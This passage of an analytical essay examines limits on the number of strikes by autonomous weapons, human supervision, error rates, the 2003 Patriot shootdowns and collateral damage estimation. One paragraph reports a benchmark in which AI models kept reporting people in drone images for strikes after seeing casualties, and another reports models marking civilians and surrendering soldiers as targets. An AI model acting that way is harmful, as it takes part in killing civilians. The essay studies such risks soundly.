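The same mistake can even occur in different types of weapons. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes Ukrainian companies that build self-contained modules for navigation and target recognition. The same module can go into small quadcopters, long-range strike drones and gun turrets on ground vehicles, so a fault in its software may be present in all of them.

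Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters that suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The developers knew about the date line, but their tests had missed its effect on the software. Eight independent failures at the same moment would have been almost impossible. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, Scharre says that, in the extreme case, an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until its magazine was empty, while others of its type did the same.

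Real attacks probably involve both kinds of mistake. One munition may confuse an excavator with a tank because of an odd viewing angle, while all the munitions are somewhat prone to misidentifying excavators. The expected number of wrong strikes is *np* whatever the mix, so a commander who knows only *p* cannot tell how bad the worst outcome might be.

### What a cap changes

Now suppose the launcher must stop after every 10 strikes until a human allows it to continue. If somebody just presses a button each time, the four batches have the same effect as one batch of 40. With the shared mistake, the expected number of wrong strikes is still 0.8, with a 2% chance that all 40 strikes are wrong.

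The expected number of wrong strikes falls if a person uses each pause to examine what the weapon has hit. If that person always recognises a misfit, the wrong strikes stop after the first batch and the expected number is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. If they recognise it half the time, the second batch goes ahead with probability one half, the third with one quarter and the fourth with one eighth, so the expected number is 0.02 × (10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25) = 0.375.

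In general, the expected number of wrong strikes is *qb*(1 − (1 − *c*)ᵐ) / *c*, where *q* is the chance of a misfit, *b* is the number of strikes in a batch, *m* is the number of batches and *c* is the chance that a check catches the misfit.

A hard limit of 10 strikes would also reduce the expected number of wrong strikes to 0.2, without any checks. But it would leave 30 munitions unused even in the 98% of attacks where the profile fits. If re-authorisation works reliably, the commander gets the same protection and can still use all 40 munitions when the profile fits, which is a strong argument for combining a cap with re-authorisation.

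Pausing for review between strikes may not work well. The expected number of wrong strikes, 0.375, assumes that every pause brings a fresh chance to notice the problem, but a reviewer who misses it once because the images are poor may well miss it again. If half of reviewers always catch the problem and the other half never do, the expected number rises to 0.5.

More frequent checks may not help either. Eight batches of five would reduce the expected number to about 0.2 if each check still caught the misfit half the time. But if hurried reviewers caught it only 20% of the time, the number would be about 0.42, which is higher than with four batches and more careful checks.

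*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. Those soldiers were reviewing AI-generated targets before a strike, not the results of an autonomous attack, and the reports do not establish how many errors they caught.

Giving the review to another AI model would save time, but the review would have no effect if the model never stopped the attack. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by Vals AI, which benchmarks AI models, describes a simulated survey in which general-purpose models reported whether people were visible in drone images. Strikes followed the positive reports, and the models then saw the results. Most continued the survey after seeing casualties. GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations and received an image of the aftermath after 20 of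 its reports. The experiment tested whether models would refuse to take part, so it does not measure how well they recognise a misfit.

Reviewing past strikes does much less to prevent independent mistakes, because an error in one batch does not make an error in the next more likely. To reduce those mistakes, the reviewer would have to check each new target before the weapon struck it. A rule that ended the attack after any wrong strike would often end a sound attack early. Even if the profile fitted the area and only 2% of strikes went wrong by chance, there would be a 45% chance of at least one wrong strike in the first 30.

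The reviewer therefore needs to work out which kind of mistake has occurred. Devitt proposes a Bayesian approach to such decisions, in which people or machines revise their probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose the commander gives a 2% chance before the launch that the profile is a complete misfit, meaning every strike would go wrong, and expects 2% of strikes to go wrong even if the profile fits. If the reviewer examines one randomly chosen strike and finds that it was wrong, the probability of a misfit rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02), or about 51%. If a second randomly chosen strike was also wrong, the probability rises to 98%. So two confirmed wrong strikes can be enough to justify stopping, but the reviewer has to be able to see what the munitions hit.

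### Does a larger attack bring proportionately more advantage?

One objection to a cap is that military advantage also grows with the number of strikes. With a 2% error rate, the launcher makes 49 correct strikes on average for every wrong one, whether it fires 10 munitions or 40. If the expected harm from 10 strikes is not excessive compared with the advantage, the same should be true of 40. The objection is sound when each correct strike is worth about as much as the last and the error rate stays the same. An attack on a large tank formation in an empty desert might meet both conditions, and a cap would then reduce harm only by making the attack smaller.

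Those conditions often stop holding as an attack goes on. If the enemy unit stops fighting after losing 12 vehicles, the remaining 28 strikes add 0.56 expected wrong strikes for very little military advantage. A second munition that hits a wrecked tank also endangers people nearby for little military advantage.

The share of wrong strikes can also rise as an attack goes on, because tanks are destroyed or drive away while civilian traffic keeps arriving. With the sensor that is right 95% of the time and 100 civilian vehicles in the square, it rises from 30% when there are 12 tanks to 72% when only two are left. This makes the later strikes much harder to justify than the earlier ones.

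When mistakes are shared, the average is still 49 correct strikes to one wrong one, but the commander also accepts a 2% chance of 40 wrong strikes with no military advantage. The proportionality rule includes no method for weighing a small chance of a very bad result. A commander who looks only at the average would treat this launch like one with independent mistakes. A more cautious commander might refuse it, or release 10 munitions first. Even a favourable ratio would not excuse a commander from the separate duty to verify targets.

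A cap may restrict armed forces less if their weapons have better guidance. According to The Decoder, CSIS found that Ukrainian forces using AI guidance often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. To attack 12 vehicles, they would need 12 to 24 drones rather than about 100. A cap of 24 force applications would have ruled out such an attack without AI guidance but might allow it with AI guidance.

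But more accurate weapons can lead to more strikes. Moyes makes this point about weapons designed to recognise ambulances and other protected objects. If commanders think such a weapon is safe in more places, they may carry out more attacks with it. For example, if the error rate fell from 2% to 1% but the number of strikes rose from 40 to 120, the expected number of wrong strikes would rise from 0.8 to 1.2.

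### Published error rates

No armed force appears to have published a wrong-strike rate for an autonomous weapon in 2025 or 2026. The available tests and battlefield reports mostly measure something else.

*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, an undated announcement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the clearest test design. (Brave1 is a Ukrainian defence innovation cluster.) Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle twice. In each attempt, a drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to the vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six companies succeeded.

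This was a test of guidance, and it shows little about wrong strikes. The announcement mentions no civilian vehicles that a drone could have hit by mistake, and the ministry says that humans still decide whether to strike. Three attempts are also very few for measuring how often a drone hits its target, since one that hits only half the time would pass such a test half the time.

Battlefield reports are even less informative. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* recounts a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, that his drones autonomously found and killed Russian soldiers in a 2024 trial. The operators had no video feed or other link to the drones, so they could not see what the drones struck. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the trial. The Swedish drone that Amir described hit a target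 it had chosen, but one success is compatible with almost any error rate.

The United States has a longer record of using AI to help find targets, though humans ordered the strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software detects people and vehicles in drone footage. It found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. It also describes a 2019 strike in Syria on a vehicle that Maven had detected and human observers had missed. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so nobody outside the government can calculate an error rate from such cases.

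Vals AI also asked models to mark targets in a simulated battlefield with almost 200 camera views. The models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. These results are worrying, but they cannot give a value of *p* for a real weapon, because the testers did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy and most of the drone scenes used generated images.

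Armed forces may not know their own error rates well either. In *Artificial Intelligence And War*, Kuntz (2025) argues that the US Department of Defense lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. The problem extends beyond machine learning. Moyes quotes a 2010 legal commentary on the cluster munitions treaty, edited by Gro Nystuen and Stuart Casey-Maslen, about sensor-fuzed weapons such as BONUS. According to the commentary, it was not known what analysis had been done to compare these weapons' target profiles with the heat and shape of common civilian objects.

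Testing could narrow this gap, but testers would need about 149 independent strikes in a row without a wrong one to be 95% confident that the wrong-strike rate is below 2%. They would also need a realistic mix of military and civilian objects. The result would apply only to surroundings like those in the test, so testers would learn very little from 149 strikes on the same range about the chance that the profile does not fit somewhere else.

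## Can human supervision during the attack replace a limit?

The main alternative to a cap is to let the weapon strike as often as it finds matching objects while a person watches and can stop it at any time if something goes wrong. Military writers call this having a human "on the loop". Such supervision could help when nobody can measure in advance how often the weapon will go wrong in a particular place. With a human "in the loop", the weapon waits for approval before every engagement, which has much the same effect as a cap of one with re-authorisation each time.

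### The case for watching instead of counting

A supervisor can respond to what happens during the attack. A cap of ten stops the weapon after ten strikes, whether it has hit ten tanks or ten buses. An alert supervisor would stop it after the first or second bus, but would let an attack on tanks continue. The commander also has a duty to suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and can hardly do so if nobody is watching.

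Scharre's 2016 CNAS report describes a case from the Kosovo war. In April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was guiding a weapon by remote control towards a suspected radar in Serbia. About 12 seconds before impact, the infrared picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. A limit on the number of strikes would not have saved the church, because this was the first strike. Human supervision did save it, but the officer was watching only one weapon and was already steering it.

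Supervision has its clearest advantage over a cap in defence against missiles, where a cap could stop a ship's gun from firing in the middle of a salvo. In 2016, Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have a mode in which operators supervise the weapon but it can fire without their approval.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) accepts the need for modes in which a weapon fires without an operator approving each shot. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, has worked for more than 35 years on the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. He thinks operators who had to approve every shot against a large missile attack could be overwhelmed. He also warns that supervisors can trust the machine too little and keep it from acting when it should.

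### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor could stop the hypothetical launcher's 40 munitions in time only with a communications link to them, information about what each one has hit or is about to hit, and enough time to understand that information. The stop command would also have to work on munitions already in the air.

Ships and bases meet most of these conditions easily. Scharre notes that operators of the supervised weapons then in service sat close to them, on crewed ships, bases or vehicles. They sent commands through cables and could physically disable the weapon if the software failed. Operators have neither safeguard with a munition several kilometres away. They may be unable to recall a Harpy once it is in the air, so after a mistake they can only decline to launch another.

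The communications link may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Scharre points out that a drone could send back an image of the target and its surroundings using little bandwidth, and that a person in a nearby aircraft could receive it over short-range communications that resist jamming. Seeing the results is harder, because a munition that can strike only once destroys its own camera when it strikes, and the supervisor then needs another sensor to find out what it hit. With 40 munitions, one person might also have to examine 40 images in a few minutes.

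### How much harm can happen before anyone intervenes?

Three years before Moyes proposed his two duties, Scharre argued that the time before a human intervenes matters as much as the error rate. He considered only safety, leaving aside law and ethics.

He used the term "damage potential" for the harm that a failing system could do before anyone corrected it, which can be high even for a weapon that rarely fails. Damage potential depends on how dangerous each strike is, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon engages targets, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach.

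Scharre compared four weapons that attack radars. He supposed that they all had the same sensor and software, and the same fault that made them mistake civilian or friendly objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Human decision | Likely result of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | Launch at a known or likely radar | One wrong strike near the intended target |
| Harpy | Launch into a wide area | One wrong strike anywhere in that area |
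| Reusable drone that asks for approval | Approve each target | One wrong strike before the operator halts the rest |
| Reusable drone that does not ask | Send the drone on a mission | Wrong strikes until it runs out of missiles |

The last drone has the highest damage potential because it combines a wide search with several missiles and no human check between them.

If a weapon strikes *r* times a minute and a supervisor's command to stop takes effect *t* minutes after the first wrong strike, the weapon will strike about *rt* more times, unless it runs out of ammunition first. If every strike is wrong because the target profile does not fit the area, these will be too.

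If the launcher's 40 munitions strike at even intervals over the hour, one strikes every 90 seconds. About three more will strike before a supervisor who needs five minutes can stop them. But if the munitions detect a column of vehicles and all strike within two minutes, the attack will be over before the supervisor can stop it. The supervisor would have to stop the attack within 30 seconds to limit further strikes at that rate to ten.

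When launching the weapon, the commander does not know how fast it will fire, because that depends on where the vehicles are. Vehicles often travel together, so strikes are likely to come in bursts. A supervisor who could easily keep up with the average rate may therefore be too slow during a burst.

The supervisor's reaction time is also uncertain, because it includes working out what has gone wrong. Scharre gives the example of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Operators took eight minutes to discover that somebody had left one valve closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. They had plenty of information, including some 2,000 alarms, but could not tell which signals to believe.

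### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Official inquiries examined what the operators knew and could have done. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards the crew. The crew sent an electronic signal to check whether the object was friendly. The Tornado did not reply because its transponder had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The Patriot crew had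 about one minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The British inquiry found that the criteria in the Patriot's computer (its target profile, in the terms used here) were too broad. They covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq, and a Tornado descending to land matched the criteria.

The crew were poorly placed to notice that the system had misclassified the Tornado. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. U.S. Central Command found no negligence, according to American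 Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check the target again before the system fired. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the display. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18.

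The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different version from Central Command. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The two versions differ on whether anyone meant to fire, but in both the human check failed to catch the error. The second battery's agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because similar equipment can produce the same error.

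The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot had worked well against actual ballistic missiles, engaging all nine that threatened the areas it was defending and probably destroying them all. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The board concluded that a largely automatic system appropriate for heavy missile attacks was poorly suited to airspace with so many friendly aircraft, and recommended more control by operators.

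The one success Scharre sees in these events is that the operators could halt the system before it shot down one aircraft after another, although they did not prevent the first mistake in either case. A Patriot with no human supervision might well have repeated the error that destroyed the Tornado. This is plausible, but the campaign hardly tested it, because no crew had to interrupt a rapid series of wrong strikes. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts only 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the whole campaign, including the two against friendly aircraft.

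A cap would not have saved either aircraft, because each accident happened in a single engagement. The incidents are still evidence that supervisors can miss a first mistake.

A very tight limit can prevent a defence system from firing in time. After the second accident, the U.S. Air Force prohibited Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that procedure, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop.

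### Why supervisors trust the machine too much

Hawley's 2007 study traces the accidents to decisions the Army had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. The Army's own investigators criticised the training for relying on "rote drills", and thought the system too lethal for crews with so little preparation. The Army also often placed inexperienced people in key positions.

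More training would help, but Hawley doubts it can fully solve the problem. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that nearly always works. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After long periods without problems, operators are slower to notice faults and take over.

The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and trained them on similar incidents. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become substantially longer and that the same kinds of error still occurred in operational tests. He also complained that developers and users could claim "positive human control" when they had done little more than put a person at the console. A treaty that required only supervision could be satisfied in the same way.

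### One supervisor and a hundred robots

Each Patriot crew watched one battery, but newer systems may require one person to watch many weapons at once. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, studied this problem in its OFFSET programme, in which swarms of air and ground robots carried out missions in mock towns.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines the workload of people who commanded swarms of robotic vehicles at U.S. Army training sites. The commanders selected a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and could make small adjustments to it, but did not steer individual vehicles. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, each multiday exercise introduced more vehicles, and commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. The last exercise involved more than 100 vehicles.

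The commanders completed their missions, but Adams explains in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that their estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes the work of another OFFSET team, which tested its system at five urban ranges over four years. In one late trial, a single operator commanded more than 150 vehicles.

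These results show that one person can direct a large swarm, but directing a swarm is easier than checking everything it does. The studies measured workload and mission success, and a commander can complete a mission without noticing that one robot has misidentified a vehicle. A few minutes of overload may be acceptable when robots are exploring buildings, but if the invented launcher were striking every 90 seconds, it would strike twice during three minutes of overload.

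ZME Science reports that the overload often came when commanders had to create new tactics or reassign tasks, and had less to do with the number of robots. An attack that is going wrong would require this kind of work, so the supervisor could be most overloaded when someone needs to recognise a bad strike and stop the next one.

Supervisors can still catch mistakes that robots miss. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in a DARPA competition that sent robots underground to find and report objects. The team had planned for very little human involvement, but in the first field event its one supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location. The team then gave the supervisor more control. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, though better displays later reduced it. This is evidence for supervision, but the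 supervisor was correcting reports, which is much easier than reversing a strike.

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering and operations, argues that one person cannot keep choosing routes, assigning objectives and fixing broken links for every aircraft in a team. It proposes that the person set goals and constraints, handle exceptions and authorise important actions, while the aircraft manage their own movements. A limit on strikes could be one of those constraints.

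### When a limit has to be set in advance

The main weakness of relying on supervision alone is that it depends on a communications link, which the enemy can jam. Designers must therefore decide what a weapon does when it loses its link. Scharre calls a weapon "fail-safe" if it then attacks only targets that a human has already authorised, and "fail-deadly" if it continues to attack new targets on its own. A "fail-dangerous" weapon is between the two, as it attacks authorised targets but may also use limited force to defend itself. Jamming stops a fail-safe weapon from attacking new targets, which gives armed forces a reason to prefer fail-deadly weapons.

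Armed forces are preparing for losing communication links during operations. *GURU* cites DARPA's CODE programme, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. If armed aircraft kept attacking new targets under those conditions, nobody could call them back. Only limits the commander had set beforehand would still apply, such as a maximum number of strikes, a boundary or a time at which the attack must end.

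Very fast weapons present the same problem even with a perfect link. A Phalanx can empty its magazine in about 21 seconds, roughly a third of the time the Patriot crew had to make one decision. Its operators can prevent a long series of mistakes only if they see the first one almost immediately. A low cap could leave the ship undefended, so it is better to restrict where and when the crew turns on the automatic mode and what the gun may fire at, while allowing enough bursts to defeat a realistic attack.

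Another option is to slow the weapon down. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that autonomous systems may need to work "at human speed". In the launcher example, a supervisor who needs five minutes could limit further strikes to two or three if the weapon had to wait at least two minutes between strikes. The delay would help against parked vehicles, but much less against a column that could scatter after the first hit.

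Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders make more of the decision in advance. She says people have trouble overseeing many systems at once, systems that act too fast to follow, and systems so slow that people stop paying attention. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would test a weapon in simulation, slowed down or sped up so that they could follow it, and then write an "advance control directive" for its use. Devitt does not specify what limits the directive should contain, but a maximum number of strikes would be an obvious one.

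Some American defence writers put more weight on preventing failures. An article from NDU Press (2017), the U.S. National Defense University's publisher, emphasises existing weapons safety reviews and reliable engineering. These can make a first mistake less likely, but they do not change how many strikes can follow before somebody intervenes, so they cannot replace supervision or a limit.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint SIPRI and ICRC study (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), concludes that human control requires a combination of measures, including limits on the weapon's targets, area, duration and effects, control of the surroundings to keep civilians away, and supervision with the ability to intervene. The Patriot accidents and the swarm trials support this conclusion because they show how easily a supervisor can lack information, time or attention.

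Supervision may be enough without a limit when strikes come slowly, the supervisor can see each result, and a reliable stop command takes effect before the next strike. For example, one trained operator might watch a weapon that strikes once every ten minutes, with a separate drone filming the target. A limit would add little here, although it would still offer protection if the supervisor stopped paying attention.

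For most attacks with many munitions, a cap and supervision work better together than either does alone. The cap limits the harm if the supervisor is slow or the link fails, and the supervisor can stop a bad attack long before it reaches the cap. A commander could also set a lower limit that applies if the link fails. For example, the launcher might be allowed 40 strikes while the supervisor can see the results, but only five more after the link fails. The commander would have to choose the lower limit before launch, based on what that many unsupervised strikes might do in the area.

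## How can a commander know what the force will do where it lands?

A commander who allows 40 strikes, or five more after the link fails, needs to know roughly what that many strikes would do. The second duty that Moyes proposed for Article 36 is to understand the "actual force effects" in a specific attack. Nobody can know the actual effects before the launch, so the phrase presumably means what this warhead would do in this place, rather than a general description of the weapon.

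The commander needs to know what the weapon will strike, what each warhead will do to the people and objects nearby, and what the strikes will do together. A commander may know one of these without knowing the others. For example, they may know exactly how a small warhead damages a vehicle but not whether the weapon will strike a tank or a bus. They might also foresee the effects of each strike separately but not notice that two of them would cut both power lines to a hospital.

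### How planners estimate civilian harm from an ordinary strike

Armed forces already estimate civilian harm before many planned strikes. The American procedure is unusually well documented, most fully in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). This appears to be the latest public version. Defense Daily, a trade publication, describes a later version as classified, and the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites one dated 31 July 2024. The school, which trains American targeting staff, still teaches the same five levels of analysis, so the basic method has probably not changed much.

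An analyst usually begins with an aim point, the place where the weapon should land. The analyst looks up the weapon's collateral effects radius, within which the risk to civilians is unacceptable, and draws a circle of that radius around the aim point. If the circle contains no civilians or civilian structures, the estimate is "low" and planners may go ahead under the conditions for that level. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level.

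| Level | What the analyst uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | One radius that covers almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory |
| 2 | The largest radius for a precision-guided munition |
| 3 | The radius for a particular warhead and fuze |
| 4 | The radius for that warhead against the type of building nearby, normally with the warhead exploding underground or inside the target |
| 5 | An estimate of civilian casualties |

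Higher levels usually shrink the circle by restricting which weapon the attacker uses and how. At level 4, for example, the ground or the target building absorbs fragments. If the casualty estimate at level 5 exceeds a limit in the rules of engagement, the target needs special approval. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argues in Defense Daily that a limit of this kind forces people to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. A limit on the number of strikes could prompt a similar discussion.

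People can still get hurt when the estimate is low. At the first three levels, the circle is large enough that a person standing unprotected outside it has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. The radius also allows for error in where the weapon lands. Analysts combine the delivery error, *D*, with the error in locating the target, *L*, for a total error of √(*D*² + *L*²). Each error is the radius of a circle that should contain the true point 90% of the time. If the delivery error were 6 metres and the location error 8 metres, the total error would be 10 metres.

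The procedure leaves out some important risks. Analysts assume that the weapon will work as designed, and they do not count passing cars or pedestrians whose presence they cannot predict. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also note that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target, and an accurate estimate of the area the weapon will affect does not protect people in a vehicle mistaken for the target.

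A high estimate does not forbid an attack. The Joint Chiefs write that commanders should not use the method as the only reason to delay fire on a lawful target. The French military's doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise presents its method as a decision aid, not a set of restrictions.

### When the weapon chooses the aim point

A commander who launches the 40 munitions has no aim points to give the analyst. American staff must positively identify the target before estimating any harm. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 version, they must be reasonably sure that the target is lawful and must have defined it by both its function and its location. The launcher's target profile describes a type of object but gives no location, so on a strict reading analysts could not begin the estimate.

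If a vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere in the five-kilometre square, the error formula gives a radius of about 2.8 kilometres for a circle that contains it 90% of the time. A delivery error of a few metres adds very little to that uncertainty. A more accurate munition will hit its chosen vehicle more reliably, but the commander will know no more about where that vehicle is.

The American procedure deals with unknown points of impact through the outline method, in which analysts measure the radius outwards from the edge of the whole target, such as a base. For the launcher, the outline would have to enclose all 25 square kilometres, and a single inhabited house would make the estimate high. A square with one farmhouse would get the same result as a town until the analyst estimated casualties.

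The procedure for moving targets is more promising. Analysts may draw a circle around each civilian object near the target's likely route, instead of around the target itself. The estimate is low if they are reasonably confident that the target will be outside these circles when the weapon goes off. The launcher's commander could have staff draw a circle around every house in the square. The map would then show where a strike would endanger a house, even though nobody knows where the strikes will land.

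Suppose the square contains 100 farmhouses, spaced well apart, and the launcher's munitions carry either a small penetrator that is dangerous within 10 metres or a fragmentation warhead that is dangerous within 150 metres. (The launcher and both distances are hypothetical.) Circles with these radii around the houses would cover about 0.1% of the square for the penetrator and about 28% for the fragmentation warhead. The share of strikes that fall inside the circles could be much higher than these percentages, because vehicles use roads and people build houses beside roads.

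If the munitions can determine their own position, the commander could program the circles as no-strike areas. This safeguard would not depend on a sensor recognising a civilian. It would protect people at home but not people in the fields or on the road.

Analysts could make up for missing information during the attack only if each munition waited for them. American forces have a quicker "field" estimate for fleeting targets, which a forward observer or aircrew typically gives orally. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the method and say it can increase risk. It also still requires a person who knows where the target is.

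### A small penetrator and a fragmentation warhead

With a small penetrator, the commander mainly needs to know what the munition will hit. The Joint Chiefs reason similarly about direct-fire weapons. They do not require the full procedure for a tank's cannon, or for aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres, because the danger to civilians comes from where the rounds land, not from the warhead's explosive effects.

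With a fragmentation warhead, the commander also needs to know who will be near each matching vehicle when the warhead strikes, and nobody can specify that time in advance. A tank beside an empty road may be a suitable target when the search begins, but not 20 minutes later when a family is walking past. The danger also depends on the ground. The standard American radii assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs warn that a warhead can be dangerous over a significantly greater distance on flat, open ground. Munitions searching 25 square kilometres could encounter both kinds of terrain in one attack.

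Planners of an ordinary strike can often reduce the danger from fragments by making the warhead explode underground, bringing it in from a direction that sends most fragments away from a house, or moving the aim point. The launcher's commander can do little of this for a vehicle that nobody has found yet. Exploding the warhead inside the target would not solve the problem either, because the Joint Chiefs do not consider a moving vehicle substantial enough to contain the fragments.

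A small penetrator can still endanger civilians. Its limited reach does not protect the passengers of a bus it hits by mistake, and a tank loaded with ammunition may explode when hit, endangering a house beside it. American estimates exclude such secondary explosions because analysts cannot consistently measure or predict them, but the Joint Chiefs ask commanders to keep the added risk in mind. A commander who has picked out one tank can at least check whether it is next to a house.

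### What several strikes do together

When a target facility has several aim points, American analysts give the whole facility the highest rating of any of them. If three aim points are rated level 2 low, level 3 low and level 4 low, the facility is rated level 4 low. This makes sense for deciding how carefully to use the weapon. But the rating does not measure the total risk, because it would be the same with 30 aim points at those levels as with three.

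Suppose each of the 40 munitions strikes a vehicle while one person is standing just outside the circle, where the chance of a serious wound is slightly under 10%. The expected number of seriously wounded people would be almost four. The true number would probably be smaller, because the US military rounds its radii up and most strikes would not have a bystander at exactly that distance. Even so, a low risk from each strike does not mean a low risk for the launch as a whole.

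Damage can also build up. One explosion may weaken a wall, and another in the same yard may bring it down. People who run to help after one strike may be within range of the next. A commander who multiplies the harm from a typical strike by 40 would miss both effects.

Harm from damaged services is even harder to foresee. The ICRC holds that a commander must count reasonably foreseeable indirect, or "reverberating", effects, however far away or long after the attack they occur. The American procedure treats civilian power lines as protected objects, but if planners cannot avoid endangering one, the estimate is still low as long as the strike threatens nothing else.

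For example, a hospital might have two power lines, either of which could keep it running. The estimated civilian harm from a strike near either line alone could be low, but strikes near both could leave the hospital without power. A planner who knew both aim points could see this on a map. The launcher's commander can see only that both lines cross the square and that armoured vehicles might park near either of them.

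Analysts can do some of this work before an autonomous attack. American analysts already check whether a strike could release toxic chemicals, cause a flood or start an uncontrollable fire. For the launcher, they could look for chemical works, dams, pumping stations and power lines throughout the square. The commander could then move the square or exclude parts of it without predicting any particular strike.

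States addressed indirect harm in the Political Declaration on Strengthening the Protection of Civilians from the Humanitarian Consequences arising from the use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas, adopted in Dublin in November 2022. Ireland led the process, and a US delegation took part in the negotiations, according to *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements* (2025). The declaration is not legally binding, but the more than 80 states that have endorsed it undertake to consider the direct and indirect effects on civilians that they can reasonably foresee. They also undertake to restrict or refrain from using explosive weapons in populated areas, as appropriate, when they expect this to harm civilians.

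The declaration sets no maximum warhead size or number of strikes. It therefore gives more support to Moyes's proposal that commanders should understand the effects of force than to his proposal to limit how many times a weapon may apply it. But the two proposals are connected, because a state that endorsed the declaration would find it hard to foresee the indirect effects of 40 strikes at unknown points in a town.

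### Where the knowledge can come from

Commanders depend on other people for most of what they know about a weapon. They need to understand the practical consequences of the sensor values that trigger a strike, and testers must discover those consequences and explain them. Moyes does not expect commanders to learn the exact values.

Useful tests would include civilian traffic as well as tanks and take place in conditions like those of a real attack. The ICRC stresses that the time of day, the weather and enemy deception can all affect a sensor. It draws a comparison with guided munitions, whose users need to know whether the weapon relies on a laser, which smoke can block, or on satellite signals, which an enemy can fake. Testers would also need to measure the warhead's effects on different kinds of ground and near different buildings.

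The launcher's test results could lead to a short written warning about what else matches the target profile. Commanders might learn from it that the munitions also attack tracked excavators and confuse buses with armoured vehicles more often at night, and that nobody has tested them in snow. Moyes thinks it would be "wholly unsatisfactory" for a commander to excuse the destruction of civilian vehicles by saying they did not know the profile included such vehicles. A written warning would make that excuse much harder to use.

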